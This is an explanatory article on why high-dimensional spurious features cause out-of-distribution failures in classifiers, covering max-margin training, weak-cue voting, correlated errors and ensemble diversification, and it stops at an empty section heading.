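# Why high-dimensional spurious features can cause failures of out-of-distribution generalisation

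## What spurious features are, and what their dimension means

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its answers fit a collection of labelled examples, called the training set. The classifier can come to rely on anything in the inputs that correlates with the labels. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on data that differ systematically from the training set. Many known failures occur because the classifier relied on something that correlated with the label in training but no longer did in the new data.

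A standard example of a spurious feature is the background in photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so on ordinary photographs a classifier can separate the two animals by shape, background colour or a mixture of both. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial recognition system on pictures of cows in different places. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but for cows on a beach its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow".

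In this example, the animal's shape is a core feature (many papers say "invariant feature"), meaning that its relation to the label holds both in training and at test time. The background is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in training, but that relation can change at test time. An in-distribution test uses fresh examples from the training distribution, so if cows and grass nearly always appear together there, it can't distinguish a classifier that learned shape from one that learned grass. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different distribution, such as one with cows on beaches.

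The same paper measures the difference with camera traps, fixed cameras that passing animals trigger, so the background at each location hardly changes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the two errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This removed most of the background and roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at the original ten. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations, and cropping does not remove those differences.

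For the same reason, newer results need care too. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimals as a test set of animals on common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, does markedly worse on the uncommon ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced which parts of each picture drove CLIP's answers and found that the background accounted for a small and nearly equal share of errors in both halves of the test set (6.23% and 7.26%). Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. The paper then used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of that drop may come from the editing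 itself, but the spread between classes suggests that CLIP does rely on the background, and much more for some classes than for others.

Larger models have the problem too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on 124 questions about pictures with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. All 15 scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The questions came from GPT-4o's mistakes, so the scores are evidence that models share such errors, but little evidence of how common they are.

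### Spurious relative to what

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which changes in distribution one expects. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider a class of distributions that the classifier might be applied to. They define invariant features as those used by the classifier with the smallest worst-case error over that class, and spurious features as all the others. Enlarging the class can therefore change whether a feature is spurious.

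Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate the difference with the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness has no effect on the tides, but a model that predicted tides from brightness would do reasonably well because the pattern is stable. Very few of the machine-learning papers they reviewed used a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it did harm. The theory of out-of-distribution failure is about whether the correlation holds on new data.

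In one common benchmark, the colour of a handwritten digit agrees with the label to a set degree, written +90% or +80%, or −90% when the relation is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods keep high accuracy on the first two kinds of data and do badly on the reversed kind. Relying on colour would therefore not be a problem for someone who expected only the first two kinds.

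### A running example

Real photographs are too complicated for exact calculation, so a small artificial problem is useful. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one core coordinate, which always equals y, and D spurious coordinates, each +1 or −1. In training, each spurious coordinate equals y with probability p, independently of the others given y. At test time, p falls to 1/2 or below.

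The standard numbers are n = 1,000 training examples, p = 0.55 and D = 10,000. Each spurious coordinate then agrees with the label on about 550 examples. Its edge over chance, c = 2p − 1 = 0.1, is the average product of the label and the coordinate. At p = 1/2 the coordinate agrees with the label only by chance, and below 1/2 it disagrees more often than it agrees. If p always stayed at 0.55, the coordinates would be weak but valid predictors of the label, and it would be wrong to call them spurious.

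A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. With w for the list of weights and x for the input, the output is w·x. Ordinary training follows empirical risk minimisation (ERM): it pools all the training data, including data from different environments (sets of conditions), and looks for the weights with the smallest average loss. With the usual logistic loss this average is

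(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the n training examples. The loss on an example is small when label times output is large and positive. Nothing in the formula marks a coordinate as core or spurious. A perfect solution certainly exists here, since a classifier with weight on the core coordinate alone makes no mistakes in training or at test time.

But it is far from the only way to fit the training set, which has just 1,000 examples with 10,001 coordinates each. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when a separable problem has more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions of w label every training example correctly, and that some of them generalise well while others don't. The training algorithm therefore determines which of the classifiers with zero training error is learned.

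### The margin, and where gradient descent ends up

In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal coordinate measures how cow-like the animal's shape is, and the vertical coordinate measures how green the background is. Negative values mean camel-like shapes and sand. Two cows are at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two camels are at (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). A linear classifier's boundary is a line through the origin perpendicular to w, and everything on one side is classified as a cow. If w has length one, label times output is the distance from the line to the example, counted as negative on the wrong side. The margin is the smallest of these distances over the training set.

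A classifier that uses only shape has w = (1, 0), which puts the cows at distances 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. Using only the background also gives a margin of 1. The diagonal choice, w = (1, 1)/√2, puts both cows at a distance of 3/√2, about 2.12, and tilting the line either way brings one of them closer. All three classifiers label every animal correctly, but the diagonal is the max-margin classifier, the linear classifier with the largest margin. This result depends on where the points lie. In a four-point dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues study, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight.

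This matters mainly because training tends towards large margins. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent minimises logistic loss on data that some linear classifier can separate, the direction of w converges to the max-margin direction, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

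A rough argument explains why training leads to the max-margin solution. Once a classifier gets every example right, doubling all its weights lowers the loss without changing any answer, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction matters. Each example's contribution to the next step is roughly proportional to exp(−yw·x). If label times output is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first is closer to the line and contributes e², or about 7, times as much. When the weights have grown tenfold, the values are 100 and 120, and the ratio is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. From then on, almost all of each step comes from the examples closest to the line, and w turns into a weighted sum of them (each multiplied by its label), which is the condition that picks out the max-margin solution. In the picture, adding (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (3, 3), which lies on the diagonal.

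Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the distance to that direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves 1/log t, so a training run of ordinary length can stop well short. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the max-margin tendency to homogeneous deep networks, where scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant, and saw margins keep growing in image classifiers after training error had reached zero.

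### Four meanings of dimension

"High-dimensional" can refer to the number of spurious coordinates, the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably, the size of the whole input, or the number of parameters in the model. These quantities can differ by factors of thousands.

Counting the coordinates a feature occupies overstates its dimension when the coordinates repeat one another. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the animal always covers the same pixels, and the background takes up about 100,000 of these numbers and is always either one particular green or one particular sand colour. The colour of one background pixel then determines the colour of all the others, so the background occupies 100,000 coordinates but varies along only one direction. An animal outline that moved around would add directions. A real meadow with flowers, shadows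 and bare patches could fill the same pixels and vary along a great many directions.

Statisticians count directions using the eigenvalues λ of the data's covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates a few "major" directions of high variance from many "minor" ones, and counts the minor ones by effective rank, which *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) also uses. The simplest form of effective rank, applied to all the directions, is (Σλ)²/Σλ². This equals k if k directions have equal variance and the others have none, so the two-colour background has an effective rank of 1.

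In the running example, the effective rank of the spurious coordinates depends on whether the label is held fixed. Across all examples, each coordinate has variance 1, and any two have a covariance of c² = 0.01 because they all lean towards the same label. The covariance matrix therefore has one eigenvalue of about 101, for the direction in which all the coordinates rise and fall together, and 9,999 eigenvalues of 0.99, which gives an effective rank of about 5,000. Among examples with the same label, the coordinates are independent and the effective rank is the full 10,000. Both figures are defensible, but neither measures how well a direction predicts the label, since a direction can have a large variance and be unrelated to the label.

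The size of the whole input is a poor guide to either count. Enlarging a picture from 32 to 256 pixels a side by repeating pixels increases it from 3,072 numbers to 196,608 but adds no new direction. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on computer-generated dog pictures and found that image size had little or no effect on how many examples a network needed. They also estimated that the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, have an intrinsic dimension of only 26 to 43. Intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data, and it can be smaller than the number of directions. A circle, for example, needs one variable but spans two directions.

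The number of parameters is a property of the model, not the data. It equals the input dimension in linear regression, but Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, note that the two can differ in random features models, which compute any number of fixed random combinations of the input and then train one weight for each. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, varied that number from 1 to 10,000 while using the same pictures of birds against land or water. Similarly, pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which lowers the parameter count without removing any background pixels from the pictures. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 spurious coordinates all carry the same two-valued attribute plus independent noise.

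| Case | Spurious coordinates | Effective rank of the spurious part | Input dimension | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, linear classifier | 10,000 | about 5,000 (10,000 within one label) | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| The same, but with 10,000 copies of one spurious coordinate | 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| The same, plus a million coordinates of pure noise | 10,000 | about 5,000 (10,000 within one label) | 1,010,001 | 1,010,001 |
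| Two-colour background in a photograph, linear classifier | about 100,000 | 1 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
| Simulation by Sagawa and colleagues | 100 | about 4 | 200 | any number |

The claim that high-dimensional spurious features endanger generalisation concerns D, the number of spurious coordinates, and assumes that each one adds some evidence of its own. This holds in the running example because the coordinates are independent given the label. It does not hold for ten thousand copies of one coordinate, because together they are right on 55% of examples, the same as one copy alone. The copies differ from a single coordinate only in scale. A classifier with unit-length weights spread evenly over them behaves as if it had one coordinate 100 times as large (the square root of 10,000). An experiment that spreads a uniform colour over more pixels therefore makes the spurious feature larger but leaves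 its dimension at one.

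## How many weak cues combine into one strong cue

In the running example, a single spurious coordinate predicts the label correctly on 55% of training examples, so it is almost useless alone. The simplest way to combine D of them is an equal vote, which adds up the coordinates and returns the sign of the total. This is a linear classifier with the same weight on every spurious coordinate and none on the core coordinate. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed the same problem for juries in 1785 and found that if many independent voters are each right slightly more than half the time, their majority vote is almost always right.

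### The accuracy of an equal vote

Multiply each coordinate by the label, so that +1 means the coordinate is right and −1 means it is wrong. Each product has mean c and variance 1 − c², so the total has mean cD. Because the coordinates are independent given the label, their variances add up to D(1 − c²), and the standard deviation is just under √D. The signal therefore grows in proportion to D and the noise only in proportion to √D. For large D the total is close to normally distributed, and the vote is right with probability of about

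Φ(c√D / √(1 − c²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable falls less than t standard deviations above its mean. For weak cues the denominator is nearly 1, so the accuracy depends on c√D. The last two columns of the table show what happens to the same vote if p changes at test time.

| D | Signal, cD | Noise | Accuracy at p = 0.55 | Accuracy at p = 0.50 | Accuracy at p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
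| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| 101 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 401 | 40.1 | 19.9 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 100.1 | 31.5 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.5 | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 0% |

Accuracy depends only on c√D, so halving the edge c requires four times as many coordinates for the same accuracy. Cues that are right 51% of the time have an edge of 0.02. Combining about 2,500 of them gives 84% accuracy, and combining 10,000 gives 98%.

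The normal approximation is unreliable for very small error rates, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, for any D, that the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−c²D/2). This bound is loose for small D (at D = 1,001 it is 0.7%, while the true error is under 0.1%), but at D = 10,000 it is about 2 × 10⁻²². Multiplying by n = 1,000 shows that the chance of even one mistake on the whole training set is below 10⁻¹⁸. A vote that ignores the core coordinate therefore almost certainly fits the training set perfectly, and no in-distribution test of realistic size could distinguish it from a classifier that uses the core coordinate alone. Why training would prefer the vote to a core feature that is never wrong is a separate question, which depends on margins. Tsipras and colleagues use the same sum, with Gaussian cues, in their model of adversarial robustness (resistance to small, deliberately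 harmful changes to the input).

### When the cues make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the cues' errors are independent. At the other extreme, ten thousand copies of one coordinate are only as informative as a single copy. Most real cues probably lie in between. For example, shadow over a meadow makes both the colour of the grass and the colour of the flowers less informative.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two cues. The variance of the total is then larger by a factor of 1 + (D − 1)ρ, and the vote has the same ratio of signal to noise as a vote of

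D / (1 + (D − 1)ρ)

independent cues. This is the effective number of cues. It levels off at 1/ρ however large D becomes. The correlation in question is between being right or wrong, and it is zero in the running example, even though the raw coordinates have a covariance of 0.01.

For example, suppose half the pictures show daylight and half show dusk. Each of the 10,000 cues is right 60% of the time in daylight and 50% of the time at dusk, and the errors are independent within each kind of light. Each cue is still right on 55% of all pictures, but any two cues now have an error correlation of about 0.01, because both do better in daylight. The effective number of cues is 98, with a ceiling of 99, and the formula for the equal vote gives an accuracy of 84%. The true accuracy is about 75%, because the vote is almost always right in daylight but right only half the time at dusk. The effective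 number gives the correct variance, but the accuracy calculated from it can be wrong when the total is far from normally distributed, as it is here.

So a correlation that would be hard to notice between any two cues is enough to make almost all of the 10,000 redundant. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached the same general conclusion, that estimates from dependent sources are together worth a smaller number of independent estimates.

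Measured correlations can be much larger than 0.01. Some of the clearest measurements come from panels of language models that serve as judges. The same formula applies to their votes, although the judges are whole models rather than cues in a picture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates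 Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten other judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. If spurious cues were as correlated as either panel, 10,000 of them would be equivalent to fewer than five independent cues, and with an edge of 0.1 the vote would be right less than 60% of the time.

### What happens to the vote at test time

If every cue loses its edge at test time, the vote is right half the time at any D. If every edge reverses, so that p falls from 0.55 to 0.45, accuracy drops by ten points at D = 1 and from nearly 100% to nearly 0% at D = 10,000. Each cue changes by the same small amount in both cases, but with many cues the vote amplifies that change, just as it amplified the edge in training.

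The vote can still be accurate if only some of the cues fail. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 cues reverse and the other 6,000 keep their edge. The expected total is 0.1 × (6,000 − 4,000) = 200, the noise is still about 100, and the vote is right 98% of the time. With 4,500 reversed cues it is right 84% of the time, with 5,000 half the time, and with 5,500 only 16% of the time. Cues that merely lose their edge do less damage, since they add noise without pulling the total the wrong way. Even if 8,000 cues lose their edge, the remaining 2,000 keep the vote right 98% of the time.

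Now suppose each cue has a 40% chance of reversing in a new environment. If the cues reverse independently, close to 4,000 of them reverse in each environment, and the vote is always about 98% accurate. If one common cause reverses all of them or none, the vote is almost always right in 60% of environments and almost always wrong in the other 40%. In both cases, a single cue is right 51% of the time averaged over environments, and the cues' errors in training are independent, so neither that average nor the training set can be used to tell the two cases apart.

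Even two cues can mislead a real network much more together than separately. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made composite pictures of city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each matched the type of car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. A network with standard training scored 97.6% in distribution. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were. The last drop left it at 28.4%, well below guessing, so the two cues together usually outweighed the car itself. Part of that drop may be due to the rarity of such pictures, since only one training picture in 400 had two misleading cues.

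Suppressing one cue made the network more dependent on the other. When Li and colleagues reweighted the training pictures using only background labels, the drop in accuracy from a misleading background shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop from a misleading object grew from 11.3 to 26.9. The opposite strategy would be to make a classifier rely on more spurious cues, and less on each one.

### Spurious feature diversification

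An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained models. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, suggested that ensemble members pick up different spurious correlations, whose effects partly cancel in the average. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

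The model has three classes. Core features always indicate the right class, and spurious features also do so in training. At test time, each spurious feature keeps its relation to a class with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it indicates one of the three classes at random. The spurious features fail independently of one another. Each trained classifier uses some core features and some spurious ones, all weighted equally, so it amounts to a vote over the three classes.

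The paper uses a brown dog on grass to illustrate the benefit of averaging. In the training images, the dogs were black and stood on a floor, the cows stood on grass, and the camels were brown. A model that uses shape and background scores the new image 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. A model that uses shape and fur scores it 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models misclassify the image, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which give the correct class. Averaging leaves the dog score unchanged because both models use shape, and it halves the two wrong scores because each comes from only one model.

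With two classes this can't happen, because if both models favour the wrong label, so does the average of their outputs. In the running example, averaging therefore helps only on inputs where one model favours the right label by more than the other favours the wrong one.

Lin and colleagues analyse two models that each use two core and three spurious features, with no features in common. One model alone is wrong when all three of its spurious features indicate the same wrong class. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the result is a tie, which counts as half an error. The error rate is therefore 5q³/27. (The paper's first proposition gives q³/9, but its simulation matches 5q³/27.) The average of the two models has four core features, so at least four of its six spurious features must indicate the same wrong class for it to fail. At q = 0.9, the simulated accuracy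 is 86.6% for one model and 97.4% for the average.

For a model with v core and s spurious features, the accuracy rises with

t = (1 − q)√s + v/√s.

Averaging two models of the same size with no spurious features in common multiplies t by √2. This is the square-root law of the equal vote, with twice as many voters. Adding spurious features to a single model, however, can lower t. With v = 5, s = 20 and q = 0.9, t is 1.57. Doubling s to 40 lowers it to 1.42, while averaging two models with s = 20 raises it to 2.21. Averaging doesn't dilute the core features, because it doubles their total weight along with the number of spurious features. The theory also predicts that an average can be worse than its better member if the other member has learned no core features, or is so confident that it dominates the average.

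The main experiment used pictures of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. In training, each patch had a fixed colour for each digit. At test time each patch independently took a random colour with probability q. Lin and colleagues trained small networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared them with networks trained on a version in which all 32 patches were identical. These are the test accuracies at q = 0.8:

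| Networks in the ensemble | 32 independent patches | 32 identical patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 64.9% | 27.8% |

With identical patches, an ensemble of any size scores almost exactly 28%. Colour alone would give the same score, because it stays right 20% of the time and is right by chance in one in ten of the remaining cases. The networks evidently learned almost nothing about the digits' shapes. With independent patches, even a single network does much better, so more spurious dimensions clearly help here. An equal vote over all 32 patches would be right on roughly nine in ten test pictures, so even 16 networks together use the patches unevenly.

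Lin and colleagues programmed the patches to fail independently, so the experiment is good evidence that networks behave as the theory predicts when cues fail independently. It doesn't test whether cues in real photographs fail this way. The theory also concerns average accuracy over random failures. In a test set where every patch took the colour of the same wrong digit, an ensemble that relied on the patches would fail as badly as its members.

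### Evidence from real pictures and text

Lin and colleagues studied real photographs using WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of two models instead of their outputs, in this case CLIP and a copy of CLIP trained further on ImageNet. Average accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 58.1% for CLIP, 53.8% for the retrained copy and 63.0% for the WiSE-FT model. The WiSE-FT model was right on a substantial number of pictures that both of the others got wrong, as the dog example would suggest. The retrained copy's predictions on shifted pictures were also far too confident, and retraining with methods that discourage overconfidence raised the WiSE-FT model's average to 64.9%.

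These results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. *Model Stock* (2024) attributes the success of WiSE-FT to its weights lying closer to the centre of the distribution of weights that training produces, and argues that this may matter more than diversity. Ensembles can also help when no correlation has changed. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) proves that large enough ensembles of one kind cope with severe shifts in the inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. These ensembles benefit from pooling more training points in regions where they are scarce. Better out-of-distribution accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that spurious features are cancelling out.

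The theory also predicts that averaging models that share a spurious cue should achieve little. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021) reports results on tinted photographs in which the tint predicts the label only in training. Two models misled by colour scored 17.6% and 13.5%, and their ensemble scored 16.6%. A model that saw only edges scored 57.3%, and averaging it with the first colour-reliant model gave 44.3%. That is better than the colour-reliant model but much worse than the edge model, as the theory predicts when one member is far weaker. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), an ensemble of three networks scored 95% on digits when colour was a moderately reliable cue in training, but 41% when it was a perfect cue.

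Later attempts to increase diversity deliberately have had mixed results. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encouraged ensemble members to disagree on hard training examples and reported better out-of-distribution results at ImageNet scale. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, found that diversity helps when averaging weights, but that diversity alone improves accuracy only up to a point. For language models, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that ensembles of small models beat larger single models out of distribution, but adding training terms to increase diversity did not seem to help.

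Whether many spurious cues are a danger or a safeguard thus depends on whether they fail together, which is hard to know in advance. In simulations in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), keeping a spurious variable reduced the error when another variable shifted, but increased it when the spurious variable itself shifted a lot. The observed inputs had the same distribution in both cases, so they could not be used to decide whether to keep the variable. Knowing where the cues come from may help more than examining the inputs. A watermark can disappear from a photograph while everything else stays the same, but moving a camera to a new place changes the plants, the soil and the light all at once. In the running example, p falls for every coordinate together, as when the camera moves, and this is the case in which additional spurious dimensions do the most harm.

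## Why training prefers many weak cues to one perfect feature

At D = 10,000, the equal vote and the core coordinate alone both fit the training set, but the vote has a much larger margin. Gradient descent on logistic loss tends towards large margins, so it favours the vote.

Proposition 1 of *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) compares a sparse classifier, which puts all its weight on the core coordinate, with one that uses only the spurious coordinates. The two do about equally well in distribution, and the sparse classifier does far better out of distribution, but the spurious one has the larger margin if D is large enough.

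### The margin of the equal vote

When its weight vector is scaled to unit length, the core-only classifier has a weight of 1 on the core coordinate. The label times the output is then 1 on every example, so the classifier's margin is 1.

For the vote to have unit length, each of the D spurious coordinates gets a weight of 1/√D. On a given example, label times output is

(1/√D) Σ y xⱼ,

where the sum runs over the spurious coordinates. Dividing the vote's total by √D leaves a mean of c√D, which is 10 for the standard numbers, and a standard deviation just under 1 at any D. Adding coordinates therefore moves typical examples further from the boundary without scattering them more widely.

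The margin depends on the worst training example, not the typical one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total for one example falls more than t below its mean with probability at most exp(−t²/2). The chance that this happens to at least one of n examples is at most n times as large. Setting n exp(−t²/2) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives t = √(2 ln(n/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the margin of the vote is therefore at least

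m = c√D − √(2 ln(n/δ)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 4.45, so at D = 10,000 the vote has a margin of at least 5.55. It is sure to beat the core coordinate (with 95% probability) once m exceeds 1, which means

D > (1 + √(2 ln(n/δ)))² / c².

This comes to about 3,000 coordinates for the standard numbers, which is cautious because it allows for the worst of 1,000 examples lying 4.45 standard deviations below the mean. The worst example typically lies 3.2 below, so in a typical training set the vote overtakes the core coordinate at about D = 1,800.

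The number of training examples matters much less than the edge, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from a thousand examples to a million would raise the threshold from about 3,000 to about 4,600. At D = 10,000, it would take more than 10²¹ examples to expect the vote to misclassify even one. Collecting more data from the same distribution is therefore almost useless as a defence.

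### An error in the printed condition

The June 2021 preprint gives a different condition for Proposition 1, D ≥ (1/(2c))√(2 ln(n)/δ), which is wrong. It grows like 1/c instead of 1/c², and for the standard numbers it gives about 83 coordinates. At D = 83, even the average of label times output is only 0.91 for the vote, already below the core coordinate's margin of 1. The vote would also misclassify about 180 of the 1,000 training examples, so its margin would be negative. Better spurious weights wouldn't help, since no unit-length choice has an average above about 0.96. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues correctly require only that the spurious dimension be large enough.

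The error probably comes from an earlier paper. According to the slides, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that models tend to rely on high-dimensional spurious features. An appendix to their paper has a proposition with a very similar condition, D ≥ (1/(2c))√(2 ln(n/δ)), which gives only 22 coordinates. The proof uses the mean of the vote with unit-length weights, c√D, but combines it with the allowance for bad luck that applies to the plain average of the coordinates, √(2 ln(n/δ)/D). The unit-length vote is √D times that average, so its allowance must also be √D times as large.

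Correcting the slip changes the numbers but not the argument. Nagarajan and colleagues require the vote's margin to be at least c√D/2, half its mean. That holds once D ≥ 8 ln(n/δ)/c², or about 7,900 coordinates, so the standard D of 10,000 is large enough.

### What the max-margin classifier does with both

Gradient descent can mix the core coordinate with the spurious ones in any proportion, so it isn't limited to using one or the other. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, it approaches the max-margin classifier over all 10,001 coordinates. We can calculate that classifier's mixture almost exactly.

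Let a be the weight on the core coordinate, and let the spurious weights be √(1 − a²) times u, where u is a list of D weights with unit length. The core coordinate adds exactly a to label times output on every example. The margin of the whole classifier is therefore

a + √(1 − a²) × (margin of u alone).

For any a below 1, the best u is the spurious-only classifier with the largest margin. Let m* be that margin. If m* is negative, no weighting of the spurious coordinates fits the training set, so the best choice is a = 1 and the max-margin classifier ignores those coordinates. If m* is positive, maximising the margin over a gives the core coordinate and the spurious block weights in the ratio 1 to m*, with a total margin of √(1 + m*²).

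The equal vote is one possible choice of u, so m* is at least m, or 5.55. It is also at most about 10.5. The smallest margin can't exceed the average margin, and for a unit-length classifier the average margin is at most the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results. That length is √(c²D + (1 − c²)D/n). A standard approximation for large random datasets puts m* at about 10.

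The core coordinate therefore gets roughly a tenth of the weight of the spurious block, even though it is always right. Including it raises the margin only slightly, from 10 to √(1 + 10²) ≈ 10.05. The max-margin classifier starts to rely on the spurious coordinates as soon as m* is positive and relies on them more as D grows, so it does not suddenly switch strategies at the threshold of 3,000.

If p falls to 1/2 at test time, the spurious block contributes nothing on average, but it still adds noise with a standard deviation m* times the core coordinate's contribution. The error rate is

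Φ(−1/m*).

This is 43% for the guaranteed value of 5.55 and 46% for the likelier value of 10. The classifier does little better than chance, even though one of its inputs always gives the correct label.

Some of this error comes from chance patterns in the 1,000 training examples rather than from the spurious correlation. If the 10,000 coordinates had been pure noise in training too, with c = 0, the max-margin classifier could still fit these patterns. In that case m* would be about 3, and the classifier would be wrong on about 37% of new examples even in distribution. At p = 1/2, then, the edge in training accounts for only the difference between 37% and 46%. With a million training examples the chance patterns would be negligible, because no weighting of 10,000 noise coordinates could fit that many examples. But the edge would still give the vote a margin of at least 4.2, and the error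 at p = 1/2 would still be between 41% and 46%.

Reversing the edge at test time separates the two effects better. If a unit-length classifier has an average of at least 5.55 on the training set, chance patterns can account for at most about 3.1 of this, so at least 2.4 comes from the real edge. When p falls to 0.45, this 2.4 becomes −2.4, while the noise is about 1 and the core coordinate contributes at most 0.18. The error is therefore at least 98%, and with m* near 10 it is practically 100%. If the classifier had been trained on pure noise, its error would stay at 37% when the coordinates were reversed.

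### An experiment with handwritten digits

In the same appendix, Nagarajan and colleagues tested the argument on a neural network trained to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures. They gave each picture a second channel of the same size, which added 784 pixels, each either 0 or 0.1. For one label, each added pixel independently took the value 0.1 with probability p, and for the other label with probability 1 − p. The two training environments had p = 0.55 and p = 0.60. At test time p was 0, so every added pixel had the value that had been slightly less common for that label in training.

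Accuracy fell to 0. The pixel values differ too little for a person to see the pattern, and each pixel alone predicts the label correctly for only 55% or 60% of pictures. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the result to the sum of the pixels, which they say predicts the label perfectly with high probability. That is nearly true here, since an equally weighted vote of 784 pixels is wrong on about one picture in 400 at p = 0.55 and almost never at p = 0.60.

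Each pixel's edge went from 0.1 or 0.2 in training to −1 at test time, a much harsher shift than a reversal to −0.1 or −0.2. Even a network that relied mostly on the digits and slightly on the pixels could fail completely under such a shift. The experiment also used only one number of spurious pixels, so it can't show how the damage grows with D. It does show that a network trained in the usual way picks up many faint cues even when it can also use the digits' shapes.

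Some theory supports extending the linear argument to networks. *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) points out that when training hardly moves the weights from their starting values, a deep network behaves like a linear classifier on as many fixed features as the network has parameters. When the weights move further, other tendencies can matter more than the margin. In a reply to a reviewer, Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which the core feature formed a spiral boundary and the spurious feature a straight one. They argue that a network would keep relying on the straight boundary even if it had the smaller margin, because it is simpler. They also say that they never meant Proposition 1 as a general law relating margin to out-of-distribution accuracy.

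### How the scale of the core feature changes the threshold

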